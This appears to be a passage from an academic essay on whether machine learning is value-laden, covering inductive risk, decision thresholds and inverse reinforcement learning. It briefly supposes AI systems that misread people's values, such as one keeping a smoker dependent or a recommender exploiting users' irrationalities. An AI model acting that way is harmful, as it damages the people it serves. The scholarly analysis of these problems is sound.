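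Dotan's use of "non-epistemic" hides this difference. The conference abstract defines epistemic values as heuristics that people presume make the theory they choose more likely to be true. Averaged over all possible datasets, no heuristic does this better than any other, so Dotan concludes that "all choice procedures are equally non-epistemic", including random guessing. A coin toss is non-epistemic in this sense, but it isn't a moral or political value. Showing that a choice is non-epistemic in this broad sense therefore doesn't show that it expresses anybody's values.

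Even if hypotheses did tie on accuracy, values would be only one way to break the tie. A coin toss, habit or alphabetical order would also work. The consequences of the choice are a good reason to use values when deciding which hypothesis to act on, but they are no reason to believe that hypothesis. If two medicines are equally likely to work, a doctor should prescribe the cheaper one, but its price is no reason to believe that it will work.

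The phrase "value-laden" is also ambiguous, and Sterkenburg clarifies it using the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between motivating and justifying reasons. For example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes to expand healthcare for elderly people because the change will make him money. Profit is his motivating reason. In public he says that elderly people get too little care, which may be a justifying reason, one that supports the vote whatever his motive. Similarly, an engineer might choose a hypothesis class because a manager likes it, although a fact about borrowers justifies the choice. For Dotan's conclusion to threaten the value-free ideal, values must help justify such choices, not just sometimes motivate them.

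A learner's assumptions can affect things people value without being moral assumptions, just as a weather forecast can save lives without being a statement about the value of life. *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026) argues that the assumption that nature is uniform plays an ethical role in machine learning by eroding human agency. A bank would raise this worry if it treated people with old defaults as if they could not change. That would be a reason to criticise the bank's use of the assumption, but it would not make the assumption itself a moral one.

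These distinctions matter for teaching the subject. Sterkenburg quotes S. J. Prince's 2023 textbook on deep learning, according to which the use of inductive inference implies that machine learning models are "deeply value-laden". The models may well be value-laden, but their use of inductive inference alone does not imply it.

### Where justification stops

Dotan can reply that the factual belief needs a justification too. The bank might cite its experience in other cities, but it would then need a reason to treat those cities as a guide to this one, and so on. This leads back to Hume's problem, so the belief may have no justification in the end.

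Sterkenburg accepts that this may be so if we demand an ultimate foundation. But then values cannot provide one either, because they would have to solve Hume's problem of justifying the belief that the future will resemble the past. A concern for the poor, for example, cannot justify that belief. So the lack of an epistemic foundation does not by itself show that there is a non-epistemic one.

Dotan's best response, I think, would be to adapt a suggestion by Johnson, which Sterkenburg discusses in a footnote.

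Johnson suggests that because "justification has got to stop somewhere", the decision to stop at a particular point is pragmatic and so depends on non-epistemic values. This version of the argument does not require equal weights, and it allows the assumptions themselves to be factual. It is also as general as Dotan wanted, because any reasoner in any field has to stop somewhere.

The suggestion fits some cases well. Before relying on its belief about income, the bank could make a thousand trial loans to kinds of borrower it has never served. Whether it should do so depends on how much the trial would cost and how much harm a mistake would do, which are practical and moral questions.

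Sterkenburg calls the suggestion natural but objects that it assumes an account of justification on which designers inevitably make such a decision. An engineer may never have thought to doubt that tomorrow's handwriting will resemble today's. Dotan could answer that failing to check also has consequences, for which we can hold the engineer responsible.

This response has two further problems. First, values may explain why the bank stopped checking, but not why it believes that income, rather than height, predicts repayment. Second, a mathematician also has to decide when to stop checking a long proof, although a proof involves no inference from seen to unseen cases. If values enter because reasoners have to stop somewhere, they enter all reasoning by finite beings, and the no-free-lunch theorems are irrelevant. A stronger form of the response would be that the harm a mistake could do determines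 how much evidence is enough, but that is the argument from inductive risk, which doesn't need the theorems either.

### Practical choices in building a learner

Sterkenburg rejects Dotan's argument but thinks there is "something true about the conclusion". When engineers turn beliefs about a subject into a working program, they have to make choices that neither the evidence nor the aim of accuracy settles.

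The digit reader's designers wanted few mistakes, but their training method needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. A count of mistakes does not, so they used squared error instead. They also had to pick an activation function and a way of setting the initial weights at random. They had reasons for these choices, but other options might have served accuracy just as well. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase from the philosopher Wendy Parker. Convenience also influences theory, where researchers often assume that cases are independent draws from one population, partly because this makes the mathematics easier.

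Sterkenburg leaves open the disputed question of whether convenience counts as a "value" in the relevant sense. Saving computer time is a practical aim, so it is non-epistemic by the usual definition, but it is very different from a political commitment. His larger concession is that his analysis deals mainly with the learning algorithm, whereas engineers choose the algorithm together with the problem, the data and the measure of success. Because these choices affect one another, he finds it plausible that social and ethical considerations also influence the algorithm's design.

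Sikorski and Liu are more optimistic about value-free science. They point to the Robot Scientist, a system described in 2004 that proposes hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values are involved when it constructs and tests hypotheses. If so, it is a counterexample to the claim that every inference from data requires moral or social values. But the people who built the robot had to decide which hypotheses it could consider and how it would search among them. By Sterkenburg's standard, some of those decisions were probably practical, even if the robot never had to weigh a practical aim against the truth.

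## How values enter through goals, losses and thresholds

The best-known argument that reasoning from data requires moral values is older than the no-free-lunch theorems. It starts from inductive risk, the chance of harm from accepting a false conclusion or rejecting a true one.

Rudner (1953) gave the argument its classic form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner set aside scientists' choice of problems and their personal feelings, and focused on accepting or rejecting hypotheses, which even a perfect scientist must do. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan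 Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

### How sure is sure enough?

Johnson applies Rudner's argument to a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. If the program switches on the lights in an office, an accuracy of 75 per cent is inconvenient but acceptable. If it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, it should be nearly perfect.

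A short calculation shows how the costs of mistakes determine when to act. Let *p* be the probability that a shape is a person. A false positive, such as braking for a shadow, costs C_FP. A false negative, such as driving on when someone is there, costs C_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and driving on has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Braking is better when

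(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Turning on an office light when nobody is there may be about as bad as leaving it off when somebody is. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, so the light should come on when someone is more likely than not to be there. If hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake when the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds a threshold of 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01.

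Rudner's point applies to the car's decision to drive on. The car must first be 99 per cent sure that nobody is there, just as a drug company must be very sure that a batch is safe before selling it. When a mistake is more serious, the car needs stronger evidence that the road is clear, so it brakes on weaker evidence that someone is there. The training pictures don't show whether the ratio should be 99, 20 or 10,000. To choose it, someone has to weigh deaths on the road against the delays and injuries that sudden braking causes.

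Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost. Elkan also proves that engineers can build the costs into the training data by changing the proportion of negative examples. In the car's case, they could delete 98 of every 99 pictures without a person and leave the threshold at 0.5. This multiplies the odds of a person by 99, so a shape with a 0.01 probability of being a person would be scored at 0.5. The engineers would be deliberately introducing a sampling bias to express a moral judgement.

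The benefits of correct decisions matter too, and *Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022) derives a threshold that includes them. Suppose a bank loses £4,000 when a borrower defaults and earns £1,000 when one repays. It should lend if the probability of repayment exceeds 4,000/(4,000 + 1,000) = 0.8. If it also counts a benefit of £3,000 to each borrower who repays, the threshold falls to 4,000/8,000 = 0.5. The two policies use the same predictions and differ only in whose gains they count. Scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library, now supports this kind of calculation. Its documentation shows how to tune a threshold to a table of gains and costs, using German credit records as an example.

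### Can scientists leave the decision to others?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's premise that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements. He argued that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the probability that the batch is safe is 0.99. The doctor thinks infecting the child would be 9,999 times as bad as wasting a safe dose, so the doctor should use the vaccine only if that probability is above 0.9999. The vet thinks infecting the monkey would be 49 times as bad, so the vet's threshold is 0.98. The vet should therefore use the vaccine, and the doctor should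 not. If a scientist declared the batch safe or unsafe, the declaration would be wrong for one of them. The problem is worse for a scientific law, which people may apply in countless situations with different stakes.

This reply suits machine learning well, because many programs output probabilities. Johnson notes that COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is meant only for the first of five steps, assessment, according to its developer's guide. Practitioners then interpret the score and plan what to do. On this view, the program only provides information for the court's value judgement.

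Rudner had anticipated the reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey responded that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. Johnson reports that later defenders add that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. This seems right about a program that merely calculates a probability of 0.31. But somebody still has to decide whether the program's probabilities are accurate enough to use, and that decision depends partly on the consequences of error.

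Value judgements can affect the probability itself. Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), finds inductive risk in the choice of methods and the description of data, before anyone accepts a theory. The main example is a 1978 study of dioxins by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which regulators used to set limits on these pollutants. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The first examination was in 1978, and others followed in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. In 1990 the seven experts disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. The new count led Maine to relax its regulations.

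A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancerous protects public health but may burden industry unnecessarily. Calling them all harmless avoids that burden but may put public health at risk. If 10 of 50 slides show clear tumours and another 10 are borderline, the tumour rate is 40 per cent under the first policy and 20 per cent under the second. A program that learned from these labels would reproduce the difference in its predicted probabilities, and a regulator who saw only those probabilities could not undo it.

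Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help if borderline cases were equally common in every group. In this study, most of them occurred at the two higher doses, which the pathologists could recognise from other signs of liver damage. Douglas supports hiding the doses where it stops people from seeing what they want to see. She thinks values should affect only how much evidence people demand, given the consequences of a mistake, and should not themselves count as evidence.

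Two further answers concern how people use scientific advice. Douglas points out that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable effects of their errors. Johnson applies the same argument to risk scores, citing studies in which the scores swayed judges' decisions. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that advisers cannot avoid value judgements when they communicate results to policymakers. For example, an adviser who may report only "low", "medium" or "high" risk has to decide how to describe a borderline case, knowing how people will react to each word.

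### Must scientists use values, or should they?

Dressel tests Rudner's claim by imagining a perfect scientist who always maximises expected utility. This scientist can divide the weight in any way between the scientific benefits of a decision, such as opening a new line of research, and its effects on everyone else, and can even give the scientific benefits all of it. Dressel concludes that inductive risk does not force a perfect scientist to use non-epistemic values, but that the scientist sometimes ought to.

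Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject even this weaker conclusion. They argue that inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientists can be wrong. A significance threshold only helps researchers decide whether an experiment has detected a real difference, and they need many other kinds of evidence before they accept a theory. In their view, scientists' shared epistemic aims can eventually resolve scientific disagreements, whereas bringing in social values would add others that are harder to resolve.

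This argument is reasonable in science, where researchers can often withhold judgement and collect more data, but it is much weaker for a car that must brake or drive on within a second. As Johnson says, most learning programs classify cases or automate decisions, so Jeffrey's division of labour would exclude much of what people use them for. A program could still report probabilities to a separate component with an openly stated threshold. Someone would have to make a value judgement to choose that threshold, but the judgement would be easier to find and change.

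### Can we separate epistemic values from the rest?

Johnson's other argument is against the distinction on which the value-free ideal depends. It draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who contrasted Thomas Kuhn's list of virtues with one from feminist philosophy of science. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, for example, while Longino's includes novelty. If accepted theories have helped to hide women's oppression, preferring consistency will tend to keep it hidden, and preferring novelty may change that.

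Johnson draws two arguments from such cases. First, if our reason for choosing consistency over novelty is partly political, we cannot call the choice purely epistemic. Second, even a researcher who cares only about simplicity may absorb social values from the setting, because those values affect which theories look simple.

The sleeping drug Ambien illustrates the second argument. American regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for the fact that women process the drug differently on average. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women still had enough in their systems the next morning to impair their driving. In Johnson's view, researchers preferred a simple theory with one kind of body, and took the male body as the standard because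 men were the privileged group.

Suppose a learning program must choose one dose of a drug for everyone. The best dose is 10 milligrams for men and 5 for women, and 80 per cent of the people in the trial are men. The dose with the smallest average squared error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 milligrams, which is slightly too little for men and almost twice what women need. The preference for a single dose causes the error, and women bear most of it because most people in the trial are men.

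So a preference for simplicity can have unequal effects, as Johnson says. But a researcher who cared only about accuracy would also have reason to object to the single dose, because a program that could choose two doses would be more accurate for both sexes. The example therefore doesn't show that simplicity and accuracy are really social values, though social values may explain why nobody looked for the difference sooner.

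### "Canons", "biases" and "values"

Johnson's argument also depends on how its terms relate to each other. Johnson uses "canons of inductive inference" to mean anything, other than evidence, that helps a reasoner reach a conclusion. Examples include the visual system's assumptions, mental shortcuts, Bayes' rule, theoretical virtues, values, and the parameters of learning programs. The published version even uses the phrase "values (or canons (or biases))", which Sterkenburg quotes.

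Johnson says the broad term is deliberate, to avoid disputes about whether "bias" implies blame. But "value" has implications too. In a footnote, Johnson reports John Norton's warning that the word makes such criteria sound like ends in themselves that scientists may choose freely, when they are means of finding the truth. Sterkenburg cites a similar complaint by the philosopher Eric Winsberg, that Kuhn's "epistemic values" are not the kind of values at issue in the debate about values in science.

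We can test whether the argument needs the broad term by writing it out with definitions:

1. Every learner needs something besides its data to prefer one conclusion to another.
2. General virtues such as simplicity and consistency are inseparable from social values.
3. Therefore every learner depends on social values.

The conclusion follows only if the "something" in the first premise is always a general virtue of the kind in the second. The visual system's assumption that light comes from above is a counterexample because it is a claim about the world. Calling both the assumption and the virtue "canons" makes this gap in the argument easy to miss.

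This part of Johnson's case therefore depends on treating the terms as interchangeable. Johnson could repair it by arguing that justifying factual assumptions always leads to social values too, but the examples of simplicity and consistency do not show that. The argument from inductive risk holds whatever we call a learner's assumptions, because it concerns the consequences of mistakes.

### Values as causes and values as reasons

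Sterkenburg makes the related objection that it begs the question to treat a learner's assumptions as epistemic values and then argue that epistemic values are really social. He also asks what it means for a choice to be value-laden. He uses Zina Ward's distinction between motivating and justifying reasons against Dotan's no-free-lunch argument. Ward also distinguishes both kinds of reason from mere causes and effects.

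Suppose a company builds a digit reader to save money. That goal is then one cause of every later choice, including the random numbers that training starts with. The finished program also affects things people value, such as postal workers' jobs. In this causal sense all machine learning outside pure theory is value-laden, but Ward considers such claims trivial. They don't show that anyone had a moral or political reason for preferring one set of random numbers to another.

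Johnson concludes that learning programs are value-laden to the extent that they are connected to, and depend on, things people care about. This is true, but close to the trivial sense of "value-laden". To refute the value-free ideal, Johnson has to show that values help justify choices inside the learning process.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the social setting always enters into the justification. One argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability is that anyone whose beliefs don't can be made to lose money for certain. A person who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a bet on each that returns £1 if it wins. Together the bets cost £1.20 and return £1 whatever the weather. An engineer in a bank or a hospital could rely on this argument without considering the politics of either place. Sterkenburg admits that some critics find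 arguments about betting more practical than epistemic.

Sterkenburg concludes that epistemic and non-epistemic reasons both affect the design of learning programs, and that we understand the design better if we keep them apart. This is more informative than saying that everything is value-laden, because a critic can then see which choices to challenge on factual grounds and which on moral ones. It does not refute Rudner's argument from inductive risk. Sterkenburg does not discuss that argument in detail, and notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of its type.

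### What to predict, and which mistakes to count

Sterkenburg treats the choice of outputs and loss function as part of stating the problem, which happens before learning begins. Values can still enter at that stage, as an example from the courts shows.

Suppose a court wants a program to help decide whom to detain before trial. For simplicity, assume there are only two kinds of defendant and the program knows the exact probabilities for each.

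| | Kind A | Kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any new arrest | 40% | 20% |
| Probability of a new arrest for violence | 5% | 15% |

The designers must first choose the target label, which is the outcome the program learns to predict. Kind A is the greater risk if they choose "any new arrest", and kind B is the greater risk if they choose "arrest for violence". Both predictions are perfectly accurate, so the designers have to choose between them by deciding what the court should try to prevent. They may also have to decide whether arrest is an acceptable stand-in for crime.

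Suppose they choose to predict violence. They must then choose a loss function. If the program outputs a yes/no recommendation and its loss counts all mistakes equally, it will recommend detaining nobody, because neither probability exceeds one half. If missing a violent offender counts 9 times as much as detaining a harmless person, the threshold is 0.1 and the program will recommend detaining only kind B. If it counts 24 times as much, the threshold is 0.04 and the program will recommend detaining everyone.

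Counting all mistakes equally is also a choice. The philosopher Koray Karaca holds that weighting mistakes equally in the loss function merely serves accuracy, but Sterkenburg replies that aiming for accuracy does not require designers to choose equal weights. In the example, equal weights imply that detaining a harmless person is exactly as bad as releasing someone who goes on to commit violence, which few people would accept without argument.

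The designers could follow Jeffrey and leave the costs to the court. If they used squared error as the loss, the program would learn to report the probabilities, 5 and 15 per cent, and the court could apply its own threshold. But they can't leave the choice of target to the court. If the program reports only the probability of any new arrest, every threshold that detains kind B also detains kind A. A court that cares about violence could not correct this by interpreting the score more carefully, and would need a program trained to predict a different outcome.

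## Learning what people value from what they do

A court can tell a program how much weight to give missed offenders relative to wrongful detentions. Many goals are harder to put into numbers, so researchers have tried to let programs learn them from what people do, say and choose. This is one approach to value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values.

### Four uses of "bias"

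Suppose Ruth smokes 20 cigarettes a day and tells her friends every week that she wants to quit. An AI assistant has to work out from this what she values. Ruth may have a cognitive bias, such as giving tonight's craving more weight than she thinks it deserves. The assistant has an inductive bias, which is its prior over what people want. For example, it might start by assuming that most smokers would rather not smoke.

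"Bias" has two more uses in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots. Companies pay people, called raters, to compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict which answer the raters will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. "Bias" can mean that the raters lean towards answers that the chatbot's users would not prefer, or that the reward model makes systematic errors in predicting the raters' preferences.

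Suppose 50 per cent of users would prefer a blunt answer about smoking to a gentle one, but 65 per cent of raters prefer the blunt answer and the reward model predicts 72 per cent. The raters' preference for bluntness is 15 points higher than the users', and the reward model adds an error of 7 points. More ratings from the same people might remove the 7 points but not the 15. These figures don't show whether a preference for bluntness is itself a cognitive bias.

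### Any reward fits any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses someone's behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without such an assumption.

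They describe behaviour as a policy π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. The reward function *R* represents what the person wants. A planner *p* turns wants into actions, and contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. So

π = *p*(*R*).

Suppose an AI knows Ruth's policy π completely, so it can predict everything she would ever do. It still has to split π into a planner and a reward. Any reward can be made to fit π by choosing a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it receives.

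What the assistant infers about Ruth's wishes depends heavily on its beliefs about the planner. Suppose half of all smokers want to quit, leaving aside what Ruth says for now. If the assistant thinks that 10 per cent of people who want to quit give in to their cravings, the probability that Ruth wants to quit is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9 per cent. If it thinks that 80 per cent give in, the probability given the same behaviour is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent.

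An assistant that is wrong about the reward can do badly. A policy's regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and its own value. Let *R* be a reward for which the best and worst policies differ by the largest possible amount, *M*. Under −*R*, the best and worst policies change places, so any policy's regrets under *R* and −*R* add up to *M*, and at least one of them must be *M*/2 or more. Buying Ruth's cigarettes gives the assistant the maximum regret if she wants to quit, and refusing to buy them gives it the maximum regret if she wants to smoke. Tossing a coin each day to decide gives half the maximum regret in either case.

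Armstrong and Mindermann took this result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and others about agents with corrupted reward signals. One reviewer of an earlier draft, in a review NeurIPS published in 2018, thought the regret theorem added little to Everitt's and that the argument about simplicity was the new and important part.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Researchers usually get around no-free-lunch theorems, including those about supervised learning, by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some absurd explanations of behaviour are also very simple. The table applies their examples to Ruth. Her policy includes what she says as well as what she smokes.

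| Pair | Planner | Reward | What an AI would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Pursues Ruth's goals but gives in to cravings | Being free of cigarettes | Help Ruth quit |
| Indifferent | Does what Ruth does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Keep Ruth smoking and saying that she wants to quit |
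| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | Stop Ruth from smoking, from saying that she wants to quit and from doing anything else she does |
| Sign-flipped | Reverses the reward, then acts like the reasonable planner | The negative of the reasonable reward | Keep Ruth dependent on cigarettes |

All five pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs "degenerate".

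Simplicity here is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's policy is a million bits long, and the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" takes 100 bits. Any pair that fits the policy must take at least 999,900 bits, because otherwise the pair and the instruction together would be a shorter program for the policy. Building a degenerate pair from the policy might take another 100 bits, for an instruction such as "ignore the reward". The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 200 bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

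This part is proved for any programming language in which the instructions are short. Restricting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help, because at least one of the two is trivial in every degenerate pair. Accounting for running time does not exclude the indifferent pair either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest one. One of their arguments is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include the size of each such bias. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

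These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than necessary. If Ruth's brain contains goals and a faulty process for pursuing them, describing both might be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. Each degenerate pair would then have to include that description too, so it would be slightly longer. Nobody has shown whether this is true.

The sign-flipped pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. "Choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" are about the same length, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer Ruth's reward to its opposite. A small difference in length could still matter, because under a prior that halves with each extra bit, ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But the difference depends on the programming language, and it may not favour the right pair.

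Rival scientific theories can also fit all the same data, but the choice between them may make no practical difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post, gives the example of a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use this theory without making a single wrong prediction. But an AI that sets out to satisfy Ruth's preferences will act differently depending on which theory of them it accepts, even if the theories agree on every prediction about her. A comment on the post adds that an AI might notice that people who try heroin want more of it, and conclude that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it.

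### Is a "normative assumption" a moral premise?

People often agree when they judge what someone wants and which of that person's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and define them as beliefs about which rewards are more likely and what counts as approximately rational. They present their result as an instance of David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

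The comparison with Hume is loose. "Ruth wants to quit" is a factual claim. It could be true even if quitting would be bad for her, and it does not by itself imply that anybody should help her quit. "The assistant should give Ruth what she wants" is an ethical premise, but it doesn't help us work out what Ruth wants.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of how much the term covers. One, that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, is mostly a psychological hypothesis. Another, that moral values matter more than preferences based on taste, is an ethical premise, or at least a rule for resolving conflicts between someone's preferences.

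The psychological kind of bias is hard to test for. We could offer Ruth a box that locks her cigarettes away until evening and see whether she uses it. This would be good evidence in ordinary life, where we know only part of what she would do. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the AI already knows how Ruth would respond to the box, and all five pairs predict that response.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She might want to win his money, or she might love him and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see why she called. Calling because her cards give her a good chance of winning suggests that she wants money, while calling because Bob's confidence makes him seem likely to win suggests that she loves him. So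 a normative assumption can be a factual hypothesis about how someone's mind works. To test such a hypothesis in humans, we would first have to know what their brain activity represents.

Even a complete account of the brain might not settle which processes reflect a person's values and which are biases. Suppose scientists found one process that drives Ruth to smoke and another that leads her to reject smoking when she reflects. To call the first a bias and the second her values, they would need a standard of rationality, which brain scans do not provide.

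Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video recommender makes the same difficulty visible in a formula. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences and five that exploit irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

e^(−*a*² − *b*²),

where *a* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* is its distance from the user's irrationalities. Swapping *a* and *b* changes nothing, so no record of what the user watched could show which features are which.

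The label matters to the user, whose benefit depends only on the preferences. When a system knew all ten features and maximised viewing, users finished about 77 per cent of its videos, but their average score was −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. When a system chose the video closest to the user's preferences, users finished only 46 per cent, but their average score was about +3. The researchers built these values into the simulation, so the figures illustrate the problem but do not measure any real recommender.

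Dotan's argument from the no-free-lunch theorems failed because a factual belief about borrowers could settle what the data left open. The case for values is stronger here, because a bank can test its belief by lending to new borrowers and seeing who repays, but no further behaviour of Ruth's can separate pairs that agree on everything she would do. Facts about her mind may narrow the choice, and a judgement about what counts as a mistake may be needed to settle it. The theorem shows only that something besides behaviour is needed, not whether it is a fact or a value.

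### Learning biases instead of assuming them

If people have systematic biases, a program could try to learn these along with their values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why this is appealing with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student has underestimated the work. A program that assumes people are greedy for immediate pleasure might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

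Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people moving around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version that sometimes chose worse moves. A neural network served as the planner, and the program searched for rewards that would make the network's output match the observed behaviour. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

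| What the program assumed or learned | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed noisy but unbiased planning | 80% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the researchers either supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples or trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before training it on any biased behaviour. Each of these steps is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

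In new grids, the program without any such help correctly predicted 72 per cent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-perfect planning. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Its score was the same for every type of simulated person, as one would expect if its planner had learned to ignore the reward, like the indifferent planner in Ruth's case. If the researchers had judged the programs by their predictions, they would have picked the wrong one.

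When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program recovered 98 per cent of the reward, about 11 points more than the more flexible learned planners. But when the person planned perfectly apart from some random noise, the exact program recovered only 9 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI systems will need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in what psychologists know about them. They tested only simulated people and assumed that each person has the same bias in every task, which they admit is a strong assumption.

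### How much can other assumptions recover?

Economists and computer scientists have since worked out what behaviour can reveal if we assume a particular kind of planner. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people as having two simultaneously active systems, one of them deliberate. Choices between two options are not enough to separate the deliberate system's ranking from the other system's influence, but adding a third option shifts the odds between the first two in a way that depends on that ranking. Within this model, choices from sets of two and three options uniquely determine a person's preferences.

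A bias can even make preferences easier to see. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one the person prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. That choice helps only an observer who knows about the optimism, since someone who assumed the person was rational would misjudge the danger or the size of the reward.

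Intervening can also help. Methods that train chatbots on human choices usually assume that those choices faithfully reveal preferences. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that this assumption can fail. With one kind of fixed bias, a biased user behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a differently scaled environment, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is easier to detect because it depends on the user's beliefs. A period in which the user receives no rewards is enough to reveal it. The paper does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because its results assume that users update their beliefs correctly before the bias distorts them, which rules out most planners.

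Even a slightly wrong assumption about how people plan can lead an AI to misjudge what they value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three standard assumptions: perfect planning and two forms of noisy planning. If the assumption is correct, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless when the AI uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it, but not necessarily in a new one. If the assumption is even mildly wrong about how much people discount the future, the inferred reward can be very wrong.

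Suppose the AI assumes that Ruth values a point tomorrow at 0.99 points today. A gain of 1,000 points today followed by a loss of 1,010.1 tomorrow would then be worth nothing to her, so the AI cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward includes such a pair. If Ruth really values tomorrow's point at 0.98, the pair is worth about 10 points, so an error of 0.01 in the planner can produce an error in the reward large enough to outweigh a real preference worth one point.

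### What reward models inherit

The same problem arises on a larger scale with reward models, since no set of ratings covers every question a chatbot might answer. Companies usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a huge amount of text and training it further on ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of the original model remains after this further training.

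In one study, researchers asked ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, five of the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement.

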